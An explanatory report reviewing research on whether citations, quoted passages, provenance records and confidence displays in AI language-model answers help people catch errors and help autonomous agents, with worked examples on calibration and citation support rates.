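# Citations, provenance displays and uncertainty signals in AI systems: their value to people and to agents

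## What are these components, and how can one tell whom they serve?

Products built on AI language models often add information to their answers, such as links to sources, quoted passages, a record of where the material came from, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, or an account of the reasoning behind it. People can use these additions to check an answer before relying on it. Software can also use some of them, for instance to decide whether an answer is reliable enough to act on without asking a person.

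A large language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. The scaffold is the software that developers build around the model to supply tools, memory, retrieved documents and output formats. The system is an assistant when a person asks a question, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. It is an agent when the scaffold runs the model in a loop, so that the model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action with little human input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses much the same definitions. The distinction depends on use, so the same model and scaffold may be an assistant when answering a physician's question and an agent when working through 500 case reports unattended overnight.

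Some funders want to advance protective technologies ahead of riskier ones, a strategy known as differential development. They need to know whom a component serves. Funding it would fit their strategy if it improved human judgment without improving autonomous agents, but not if it helped agents just as much, because that would speed up both kinds of technology.

### Five components of one answer

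Suppose a physician asks whether a certain blood-pressure drug causes dizziness in older patients, and the system replies that about 12 percent of patients over 65 report it. (The drug, the trial and the figures are invented.)

A citation is a pointer from that claim to a source offered to support it, here a link to a trial report. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence and finds citations placed directly after the claim in 62 percent of them. The citation leads to a whole document in 43 percent of the papers, to a paragraph in 40 percent, and to a single sentence in only 12 percent. A physician who follows a link to a forty-page trial report still has to search it for the figure.

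Quoted evidence makes that search unnecessary by showing the exact passage beside the claim: "Of 200 participants aged 65 or over, 24 reported dizziness." Quotation is much rarer than citation in the same survey, at 13 percent of papers compared with 75 percent.

Provenance is the history of a piece of information. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it to include the people, activities and things that helped produce the information. For the dizziness figure, the record might show that a search returned a news article, that one model call summarised the article, and that a second call wrote the final sentence and attached a link to the trial. The citation alone would not show that the figure came through a news article.

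Confidence is an estimate of how likely the claim is to be correct, such as 0.8. An explanation is an account of how or why the system reached its answer, for instance that it relied on the trial rather than the manufacturer's leaflet because the trial reports results for older patients separately.

### Signals and displays

A component's signal is the estimate or record underneath it, such as the number 0.8 or the stored link between the dizziness claim and the trial report. The display is the form in which a person sees the signal, such as a footnote, a pop-up or a green label reading "high confidence". A program can compare 0.8 with a threshold. The green label is for people and gives less detail, since 0.76 and 0.95 may both appear as green.

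A signal can affect what a system does without being shown to anyone. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a small classifier attached to the model scores each of an agent's answers, and the score determines whether the system acts on the answer. Citations appear in the final response in 91 percent of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, but a few systems generate them only in intermediate text, for the model to use. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive uncertainty scores, which grade an answer after it is complete, from active signals, which change what the system does during the work by triggering another search, a question to the user or a refusal to answer.

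The line between signal and display is less clear with language models than with ordinary software, because a model can read words. If one agent passes its results to another (a handoff), the phrase "high confidence" in the text may influence the second agent just as it would a person. A colour that exists only in the interface will not affect the second agent unless it works from screenshots.

The same model can also yield several confidence signals. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment with three: the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, a rating on a ten-step labelled scale, and a number from 0 to 100. After answering, the model had to either commit its answer to a fictitious user or abstain. Its reported confidence tracked this decision more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct. Reported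 confidence may therefore predict an agent's next step fairly well but still be a poor guide for a reader deciding what to believe.

### Support and truth

The source supports the claim only if the trial report contains the 12 percent figure. Even then, the claim may be false if the researchers ran the trial badly.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test that trained annotators can use to judge whether a source supports a system's sentence. The system must supply the relevant parts of the source, P, along with its sentence, s, and an ordinary reader must be willing to affirm "According to P, s". If the sentence depends on context ("it affects about 12 percent"), the annotators judge the full statement it stands for. The test allows some inference, such as working out 12 percent from 24 out of 200. Rashkin and colleagues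 deliberately left the quality of the source, and therefore the truth of the claim, to other measures.

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions, fetched the pages cited in the resulting reports, and scored whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, links opened at least 94 percent of the time and pages were on topic at least 80 percent of the time, but pages supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Support fell as GPT-5.4 searched more, from 79 percent with a limit of 2 tool calls to 17 percent with a limit of 150, while the link and topic scores stayed above 92 percent.

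Onweller and colleagues call their support score "Fact Check", which is a little misleading because a judge model only compares the claim with the cited page and does not check whether the page is right. Their scoring is also strict in applying a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some of the failures may be in sentences that a human reader would never have connected with that page. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by scoring alone.

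In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) separate two measures of provenance, coverage and soundness. Coverage is the share of claims that someone can trace back to a source. Soundness is the share of claim-source pairs in which the source entails the claim above a chosen threshold. They propose storing sources, reasoning steps and claims as points in a graph. Connections are marked "supports" or "contradicts", and each supporting connection has a strength between 0 and 1. A program could then find every source for or against the dizziness claim. Even perfect scores on both measures would not show whether the trial's findings were correct.

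### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives claims a confidence of 0.8, about 80 percent of them are correct. It matters what the number refers to, because 0.8 confidence that a drug causes dizziness at a stated rate is a different estimate from 0.8 confidence that the cited page supports that claim.

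A common way to grade such numbers is the Brier score, (p - y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system makes ten claims about the drug's side effects, eight of them correct, and gives each a probability of 0.8. Each correct claim scores (0.8 - 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong claim scores (0.8 - 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. If the system had overconfidently given every claim 0.99, the average would have risen to about 0.196. If it had given the eight correct claims 0.95 and the two wrong ones 0.2, the average would have dropped to 0.01.

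The flat 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on these ten claims and almost useless to the physician, who learns that two of them are probably wrong but not which two. Software has the same problem when it must choose among lines of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with strong overall calibration are often poor at separating correct from incorrect lines of reasoning on a single question.

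### The removal test

One way to find out whom a component serves is to take it away and see who does worse. Human decision accuracy is the share of cases in which a person working with the AI's output decides correctly, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. (Accepting a wrong one is over-reliance.) Autonomous task success is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on its own. Then:

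H = human decision accuracy with the component, minus accuracy without it

A = autonomous task success with the component, minus success without it

A positive value means the component was helping. The numbers in the table and the assignment of components to rows are invented.

| Component removed | Human accuracy, with and without | H | Agent success, with and without | A | Useful to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
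| Pop-up with the quoted passage | 78%, 70% | 8 | 60%, 60% | 0 | people only |
| Hidden probability that triggers a further search | 70%, 70% | 0 | 66%, 60% | 6 | agents only |
| Stored link to the source, also shown as a footnote | 77%, 70% | 7 | 65%, 60% | 5 | both |
| Explanation that restates the answer | 70%, 70% | 0 | 60%, 60% | 0 | neither |

In practice, H can also be negative. An explanation that makes wrong answers more persuasive would have a negative H, because people would decide better without it.

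The test is a way to organise evidence, not an established measure. H is close to what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, which compares people's performance with and without access to an AI system, but this test removes only one component and keeps the AI. H and A are also on different scales, so one cannot sensibly subtract six points on a long research task from eight points on a yes-or-no judgment about side effects. H also doesn't measure time. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring the minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, and a quoted passage might halve those minutes without changing accuracy.

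*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest formal counterpart to a removal test. It defines the value of a signal to a person, an AI or a team of both as the best expected payoff from existing decisions plus the signal, minus the best expected payoff from the existing decisions alone. The paper illustrates this with an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain means a loss of 100, and carrying the umbrella for nothing means a loss of 50. If it rains on half of all days and there is no forecast, the best policy is always to carry the umbrella, for an average loss of 25. A perfect forecast reduces the loss to zero, so it is worth 25, but it is worth nothing to someone who already follows an equally good one. A low value can therefore mean that the signal is uninformative or that the decisions already reflect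 it. A removal test that yields zero is ambiguous in the same way. For example, removing a citation may change little if the quoted passage stays on the screen.

The formal measure, however, can never be negative, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore a signal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight, and so gain less than its theoretical value. H and A reflect how signals are actually used, including these mistakes.

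*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) applied a removal test to all 32 combinations of five components of an agent scaffold: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. None of these is a citation or a confidence signal, but the results bear on how far to trust any single value of A. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a small model (8 billion parameters) scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the correct answer. In single runs, adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, scores hardly differed between combinations. Only the first comparison, between tool use alone and all five components on the small model, rests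 on repeated runs, so the pattern across model sizes is suggestive. It is still reason enough to report A together with the model, the task and the rest of the scaffold.

### Random values and retraining

Removing a component also shortens the prompt and eliminates a field, which alone may change how an agent behaves. A stricter test keeps the field and fills it with random values. In the table, the agent succeeds on 66 percent of tasks with the hidden probability and on 60 percent without it. If success stays at 66 percent with random numbers, the agent was not using the information in the probability, and the gain came from the mere presence of a number. If success falls to 52 percent, the agent was relying on the values and the random ones misled it. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) strengthened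 or suppressed internal confidence signals to test whether the model's rate of abstaining would change.

An agent that ignores a signal today may learn to use it through retraining. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that first trains a model to abstain when its uncertainty is high and then restores its general abilities. Another fine-tunes agents on specialised data so that they call a tool only when their own knowledge falls short. An A of zero therefore applies only to one agent at one stage of its training. H similarly depends on experience, since a physician practised in using calibrated probabilities may make good use of a number that a newcomer ignores.

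## Do citations and quoted passages help people catch errors?

A citation lets readers check a claim for errors, but they have to do most of the checking themselves. Suppose the system tells the physician that 12 percent of patients over 65 report dizziness, but the figure in the linked trial report is 21 percent. The citation helps only if the physician notices the link, opens it, finds the right passage, compares it with the claim and revises their view of the drug.

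To catch such an error, a reader must open the link, find the right passage and spot the mismatch, so the chances of doing each multiply. In an invented example, a reader who opens one link in ten, finds the right passage in half of the documents they open and spots 80 percent of the mismatches they read will catch only 4 percent of errors (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8). Spotting every mismatch would raise the total to only 5 percent, while opening twice as many links would raise it to 8 percent. The early steps therefore matter a lot if people rarely take them.

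### Noticing and opening the source

The largest set of click data concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18 percent of the searches produced an overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15 percent for pages without one.

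The 1 percent figure may be somewhat low. The researchers collected the overviews again in April and recorded at most three sources for each, so they would have missed clicks on a fourth source or on one that had since been dropped. On a phone, Google may also hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". The data are observational, so they cannot show that overviews cause people to click less, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for query wording and each person's habits. Many searches also hardly need checking. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to open a source, but may behave differently when asking about a drug.

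People have more reason to check an answer's references when they are asked to judge its accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates this task with answers from nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, without mentioning references in the instructions. Hover and click rates stayed below 25 percent on every system. ChatGPT had the most engagement, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

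With only 12 students, one or two unusually careful people could move a system's rate by several points, so the ranking of the nine systems means little. The low rates across all nine are more informative. Mouse movements are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a student can read the name of a website beside a claim without moving the mouse to it.

### Trust without checking

Citations can influence people who never open them. The main evidence is an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). In March 2024 they invited 303 people to ask ten questions of their own choosing, and returned ChatGPT's answers cut to three sentences. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw relevant citations, which a web search had found by matching pages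 to the finished answer, while others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. Both gains were statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues write in their summary that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their regression supports this only weakly. Having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and having random ones lowered it by 0.27, so random citations scored only about 0.13 higher than no citations. The standard error on each of those two estimates is about 0.09, so 0.13 could easily be noise. The regression also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten, which makes every estimate look more precise than it is. A cautious reading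 is that citations raise trust a little and that people partly notice when the links are irrelevant.

The experiment also does not show that citations led anyone into error, because it did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers. Extra trust in a correct answer does no harm, but it is worrying that most of this trust came without any checking. Participants hovered over a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8 percent), and hovering showed only the web address. Of the people who saw citations, 42 percent did so at least once. The share was much higher among people shown five citations (59 of 101) than among those shown one (24 of 96), though the pointer is also more likely to cross a link by accident when there are five.

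People who checked reported lower trust. Checking may have reduced their trust, for instance because they found a poor source. Equally, suspicious people may check more, or a suspicious-looking answer may prompt a check. The experiment did not randomly assign participants to check or not, so it cannot separate these explanations. The theory behind it treats trust as "anti-monitoring", meaning that people stop watching over those they trust, and so predicts that distrust comes before checking.

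Another result weakly supports the same conclusion. People who hovered over a random citation did not rate the system's later answers significantly lower, although one might expect them to if what they found had damaged their trust. The evidence is weak because there were few checks and a reader may rate one answer lower without blaming the system. A better test would ask a random half of participants to open the source before rating the answer.

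### Finding and comparing the passage

The next difficulty for people who open a source is finding the right place in it. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), 16 academics thought aloud for half an hour while using language models of their choice for their own research. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

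One participant copied the phrase "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT's answer and searched for it in the cited paper, but found a match only after shortening it to "mind perception". The same method failed for others because the model had reworded the source or they could not remember its exact wording. Two participants followed links to missing or wrong pages, and a third received references that did not exist. Some sources had titles that closely matched the question but did not support the implied claim. Tools only occasionally gave the location of a claim, such as a page number in an uploaded document.

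Six of the academics said they put off verifying a claim until they came to use it in a paper or other work. This saves effort on claims they never use, but they have to remember which claims they haven't checked. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the check may never happen, and that something people once took to be true can continue to influence their reasoning.

A successful check can also discourage further ones. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked one of the four quotations in an answer. Its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. The participant accepted this as correct and did not check the other three. The study is too small to show how common this is, and it probably misses many cases in which people read on without checking, because thinking aloud captures only conscious decisions.

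Even peer reviewers check only some of a paper's citations. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers, who said they checked citations selectively and treated it as a low priority. In a survey of 203 researchers with reviewing experience, checking habits varied with the type of citation. Reviewers also have more citations to check, as the average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had about 15 in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

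Comparing a claim with its source also means looking for what the claim leaves out. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often to support the claim that opioids are not addictive. By 2017, researchers had found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter exists, is on topic, and contains the words "addiction" and "rare", so a hurried reader could easily conclude that it supports the claim.

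### Revising the judgment

Someone who finds a problem still has to act on it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested an interface that does much of the work of finding and comparing claims for the reader. It splits a model's answer and the source papers into individual claims and matches them. The reader can then see which of the answer's claims are supported, which are not, and which relevant claims from the papers it omits.

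Twenty-six NASA researchers used four papers on Mars exploration to edit two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. One draft compared the papers and the other defended one of them against criticism. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. Their trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface, a medium-sized difference. They edited about the same amount with either interface. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

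The researchers became more sceptical but still left most of the text unchanged. Time pressure is a likely reason. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned time constraints, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". They also rated PaperTrail less usable, at 4.48 compared with 5.05, and some found it cluttered on a laptop screen.

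The PaperTrail study counted edited words, not corrected mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people corrected more or fewer errors with the tool. Changing the size of a Mars base from 36 people to 50 fixes a serious error but alters one word in 300, while polishing the style can alter dozens. The sample also excludes 12 people who completed the study, some because they rushed and others because slow responses kept them from engaging. Results from less patient users might have looked worse.

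There is some evidence that sources can improve decisions as well as attitudes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources reduced over-reliance when the model was wrong. So readers' ability to use a source seems to be less of a problem than how seldom they have the time and motivation to do so.

### Do the citations deserve trust?

People rarely check citations, which matters more when the citations are poor. Two common measures of citation quality are citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, and citation recall, the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and attaches one citation to each of eight, and six of those citations support their claims. Precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 percent.

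Citation precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A system that cites only its safest claim can reach 100 percent precision with 10 percent recall. One that attaches a dozen links to every sentence may achieve high recall, but it leaves the reader to work out which link matters.

Onweller and colleagues scored 14 models on support, a measure close to precision. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77 percent. GPT-5 Mini scored lowest among the commercial models, at 39 percent, although 99 percent of its links opened and 87 percent led to a page on the right topic. The three open-source models scored between 24 and 51 percent and often failed to produce a cited report.

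Judging by these figures, a quick look at a source is almost useless as a check. All of GPT-5.4's links opened, 94 percent of the pages were on topic, and 48 percent supported the claim. If every supporting page is also on topic, confirming that a page is on topic raises the chance that it supports the claim from 48 percent to only 51 percent (47.7 divided by 93.7). Readers have to read the passage to learn much more.

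Stopping after one successful check is also risky. If 77 percent of citations support their claims, as with Claude Opus 4.5, a reader who checks one at random will usually find a sound one. But a report with ten citations would contain at least one unsupported claim about 93 percent of the time, assuming the citations are independent (1 − 0.77¹⁰).

Support also fell when the models could search more. Onweller and colleagues repeated the test for two models with seven limits on the number of tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine:

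| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 points, with more than half of the drop between limits of 2 and 10 calls, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell gradually by 22 points. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine more sources. Longer searches may also lead models to make more specific claims, which are harder to support, or to write longer passages with a single citation at the end. Such passages would score worse under the strict scoring described earlier even if the model were just as careful.

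The scores may understate support in another way. The researchers gave the judge model only the first 5,000 characters of each page when it rated whether the page was on topic. If they shortened pages in the same way for the support score, evidence further down would have counted as missing. But they compared 50 to 100 of the model's decisions with human judgment, which makes a large systematic error less likely. Newer models may also do better.

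Invented links, by contrast, are now rare in systems that search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests with models from the same companies. They found that only 1 to 2 percent of the cited links were invented, probably mainly because the systems take nearly all their links from search results rather than from memory. Onweller and colleagues mention earlier research that found rates of 11 to 57 percent, but it concerned references in scientific writing.

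The same study also found that some real links were in the wrong place. The citation directly after a claim supported it for 30 to 46 percent of claims, although the paper doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all claims or only of those with some support. Other claims were supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims had support only in pages the system had retrieved but never cited. For at least 15 to 20 percent, the study found no support in any page the system had cited or retrieved.

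A reader who follows the nearest link could therefore reject a claim that the system had good evidence for. Missing support is still a useful warning. A judge model rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, those supported only by uncited pages averaged 3.33, and those without any support averaged 2.84. All of these claims may look equally well sourced to the reader.

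### Passages shown in place

Showing the supporting passage beside a claim would save readers from having to open the source and find the passage themselves. An experiment could test whether this helps people catch errors by putting the same mistakes into two versions of an answer, one with quoted passages and one with only links. It would measure how many mistakes people caught, how many correct claims they rejected and how long they took. The two closest existing experiments compare other things.

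In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to use a chat assistant that cited web sources while writing a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Everyone could see each source's title, website and a snippet of text in one of four displays: a list that the user had to expand, a card that popped up when the pointer was over the citation, a list below the answer, or a sidebar that kept each source level with its citation.

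The pop-up card made it easy to check a source without interrupting the work. When answers contained many citations, sidebar users wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence than the other groups' essays. This suggests that keeping the source text visible and close to the claim helps most when there is a lot to check.

The study does not show that the sidebar helped anyone catch an error. An automated method graded the essays, and a snippet may not be the passage that supports the claim. The task also pushed participants towards the sources, because they first watched a video on how to inspect them and could not submit an essay until they had cited at least four. In ordinary use, where people open few links, a display that needs no action from the user might have a larger advantage, or people might ignore it.

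The PaperTrail study compared quoted passages with a more detailed map of claims and evidence. Even the simpler interface showed the exact source text when the reader clicked a highlighted sentence, so the study didn't test links alone. The extra detail made people more cautious but made the interface harder to use, which is a reason to try a plain quotation before building anything more elaborate.

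Quotations might also save time, but the published figures show little about this because they don't isolate the time needed to check one claim. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment took a median of 17 minutes to ask ten questions, rate the answers and complete a survey. The PaperTrail study had a guideline of 20 minutes per task, which covered reading, asking questions and editing.

Checking a claim is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from believing a wrong claim and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a claim has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, a check would reveal half of such errors, and believing a wrong claim would lead to an hour of extra work. The check is then worth up to 6 minutes (0.2 × 0.5 × 60), which is enough time to read a quoted passage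 in 30 seconds but not to search a long report for 8 minutes. Leaving most links unopened may therefore often be sensible, and quicker checks could lead readers to check more claims even if they become no more conscientious.

A quotation can also change d, the chance of discovering the error. Quoting the whole sentence from the 1980 letter would help, because it mentions both hospitals and patients with no history of addiction. Quoting only the part about addiction being rare would make the false claim look better supported than a bare link would. Readers can judge a quoted passage quickly only if it includes the qualifications.

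## Do confidence displays help people decide when to rely on an answer?

Readers deciding whether to check a claim usually have to guess how likely it is to be wrong. A confidence display can give them an estimate. If, as before, believing a wrong claim wastes an hour and a check reveals half of all errors, it is worth spending at most a minute and a half checking a claim shown at 95 percent confidence, and at most 12 minutes checking one shown at 60 percent.

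An interface can show confidence in the claim that 12 percent of older patients report dizziness with a percentage ("88% confident"), a label ("high confidence"), hedged wording ("I'm not sure, but about 12 percent...") or highlighting on the doubtful part, here the figure. A percentage lets the physician decide how much confidence is enough, whereas with a label the designer has already decided. Hedged wording stays with the claim when someone copies it into an email, but people differ widely in what likelihood they think a word such as "probably" conveys.

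None of these forms helps if the underlying estimate is poor. When a system shows 90 percent on answers that are right half the time, readers who believe the number may do worse than those who ignore it. Good calibration alone isn't enough, as the flat 0.8 for the drug's side effects showed. Readers also have to understand the figure as the designer meant it and act differently because of it.

People can pay attention to a confidence score and still not make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions. The participants also struggled with the cases in which the AI was unsure, so knowing that it was unsure helped them little.

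### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent investigation of these displays, combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots covered by the survey. Meta would gain from a display that raised trust, but the results offer little it could use to promote one.

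In March 2025 the researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. They showed participants mock-ups of a phone conversation with a chatbot about a drug's side effects, in which one reply was shown with high confidence and the next with low confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and several said they would use this to decide how much research to do themselves. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, although some objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains where it comes from.

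The people interviewed disagreed about what the confidence percentage measured. Some took 85 percent to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought that 85 percent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 percent of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

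Someone who reads the score as an 85 percent chance of being correct has a reason to check an important answer, while someone who thinks the system has already done the checking has a reason not to. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage could therefore increase over-reliance among some readers. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but it does show that people can understand "confidence" in different ways. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what the score represents and what evidence it rests on.

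The May 2025 survey covered 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79 percent), legal matters (77 percent) or financial planning (72 percent), compared with 42 percent for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information elsewhere or reviewed the sources. About 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time. This is hard to compare with the low click rates in the previous section, because checking one answer a month would count.

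### Before and after people learn the truth

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The answer was either correct or clearly wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

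There were six display conditions:

- no indicator
- a high- or low-confidence label under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons representing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree

People rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it from 1 to 5, along with whether it gave them enough information to judge the answer. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated trust and overall impression again. The table gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

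| Rating | Type of display, before | Type of display, after | Correctness of answer, before | Correctness of answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.3% | no significant effect | 0.2% | 48.5% |
| Overall impression | 0.4% | no significant effect | 0.3% | 59.1% |

Before participants learned whether the answers were correct, the significant differences between displays were at most 0.2 standard deviations. Participants trusted labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Sources with confidence wording scored highest for giving people enough information, 0.14 standard deviations above the bubble display. No two displays differed significantly in perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons.

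After people learned whether the chatbot's answer was correct, they trusted the chatbot far more if it had been right, by 1.9 standard deviations, and the type of display no longer mattered. This is only weak evidence against confidence displays, because they are meant to help people before they know whether an answer is correct.

The ratings from before the reveal are more worrying. People who saw some form of confidence indicator rated correct answers 3.77 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62. They also rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. So the indicator affected their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither had much effect.

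Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, and the indicator's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People seem to have given it a little weight in both cases, which would slightly help or hurt them depending on how good the confidence estimate was. The researchers also write that the indicators appeared less effective for the medical question, but their analysis of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

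Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people shown high confidence and 0.41 points among those shown low confidence. The paper takes this difference as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But people shown high confidence tended to start with a better opinion of the chatbot, so part of their larger fall may just have brought them down to the other group's level.

All of these results are ratings of a static picture. Participants did not have to water a plant or take a drug based on the answer, and they could not open a source. The effects might be larger if people had to act on the answer, or smaller if they were busy and skimmed past the label.

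### Hedged wording depends on where it appears

Early experiments on hedged wording mainly tested whether it made people more cautious, and it did. In the best-known one, by Kim and colleagues in 2024, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the answers and less willing to accept them, and the effect depended heavily on the exact phrasing. In a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues, cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

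The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues separates the effect of a hedge from the effect of putting it in the right place. In the task, a person describes a pattern and an AI model picks the matching pieces from 24 similar ones. The person cannot see the pieces or the model's choice, so a request for "the pink piece" may produce the wrong one without anybody noticing.

The researchers took recorded moves by GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and asked 210 people in the UK to judge them from the instructing person's side. For each move, participants estimated the chance that it was right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36 percent of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

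| What participants saw | Average estimate that the move was right (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78 | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 67 | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus well-placed hedges | 56 | 74% | 36% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 54 | 65% | 30% |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 62 | 60% | 50% |

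With the original messages, people thought a move had a 78 percent chance of being right, more than twice the true rate, and accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Researchers, notably Steyvers and colleagues in 2025, had already described such a gap between a model's knowledge and readers' beliefs about it. The puzzle results also show that better messages can narrow the gap, and that some of the improvement can come without a confidence signal. The plain description of the piece, with no hedge, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, presumably because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

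Well-placed hedges cut it by another 21 points. The researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which no real product could do. People who saw these hedges distinguished right from wrong moves about as well as people who could see the board, so readers can make good use of a reliable warning.

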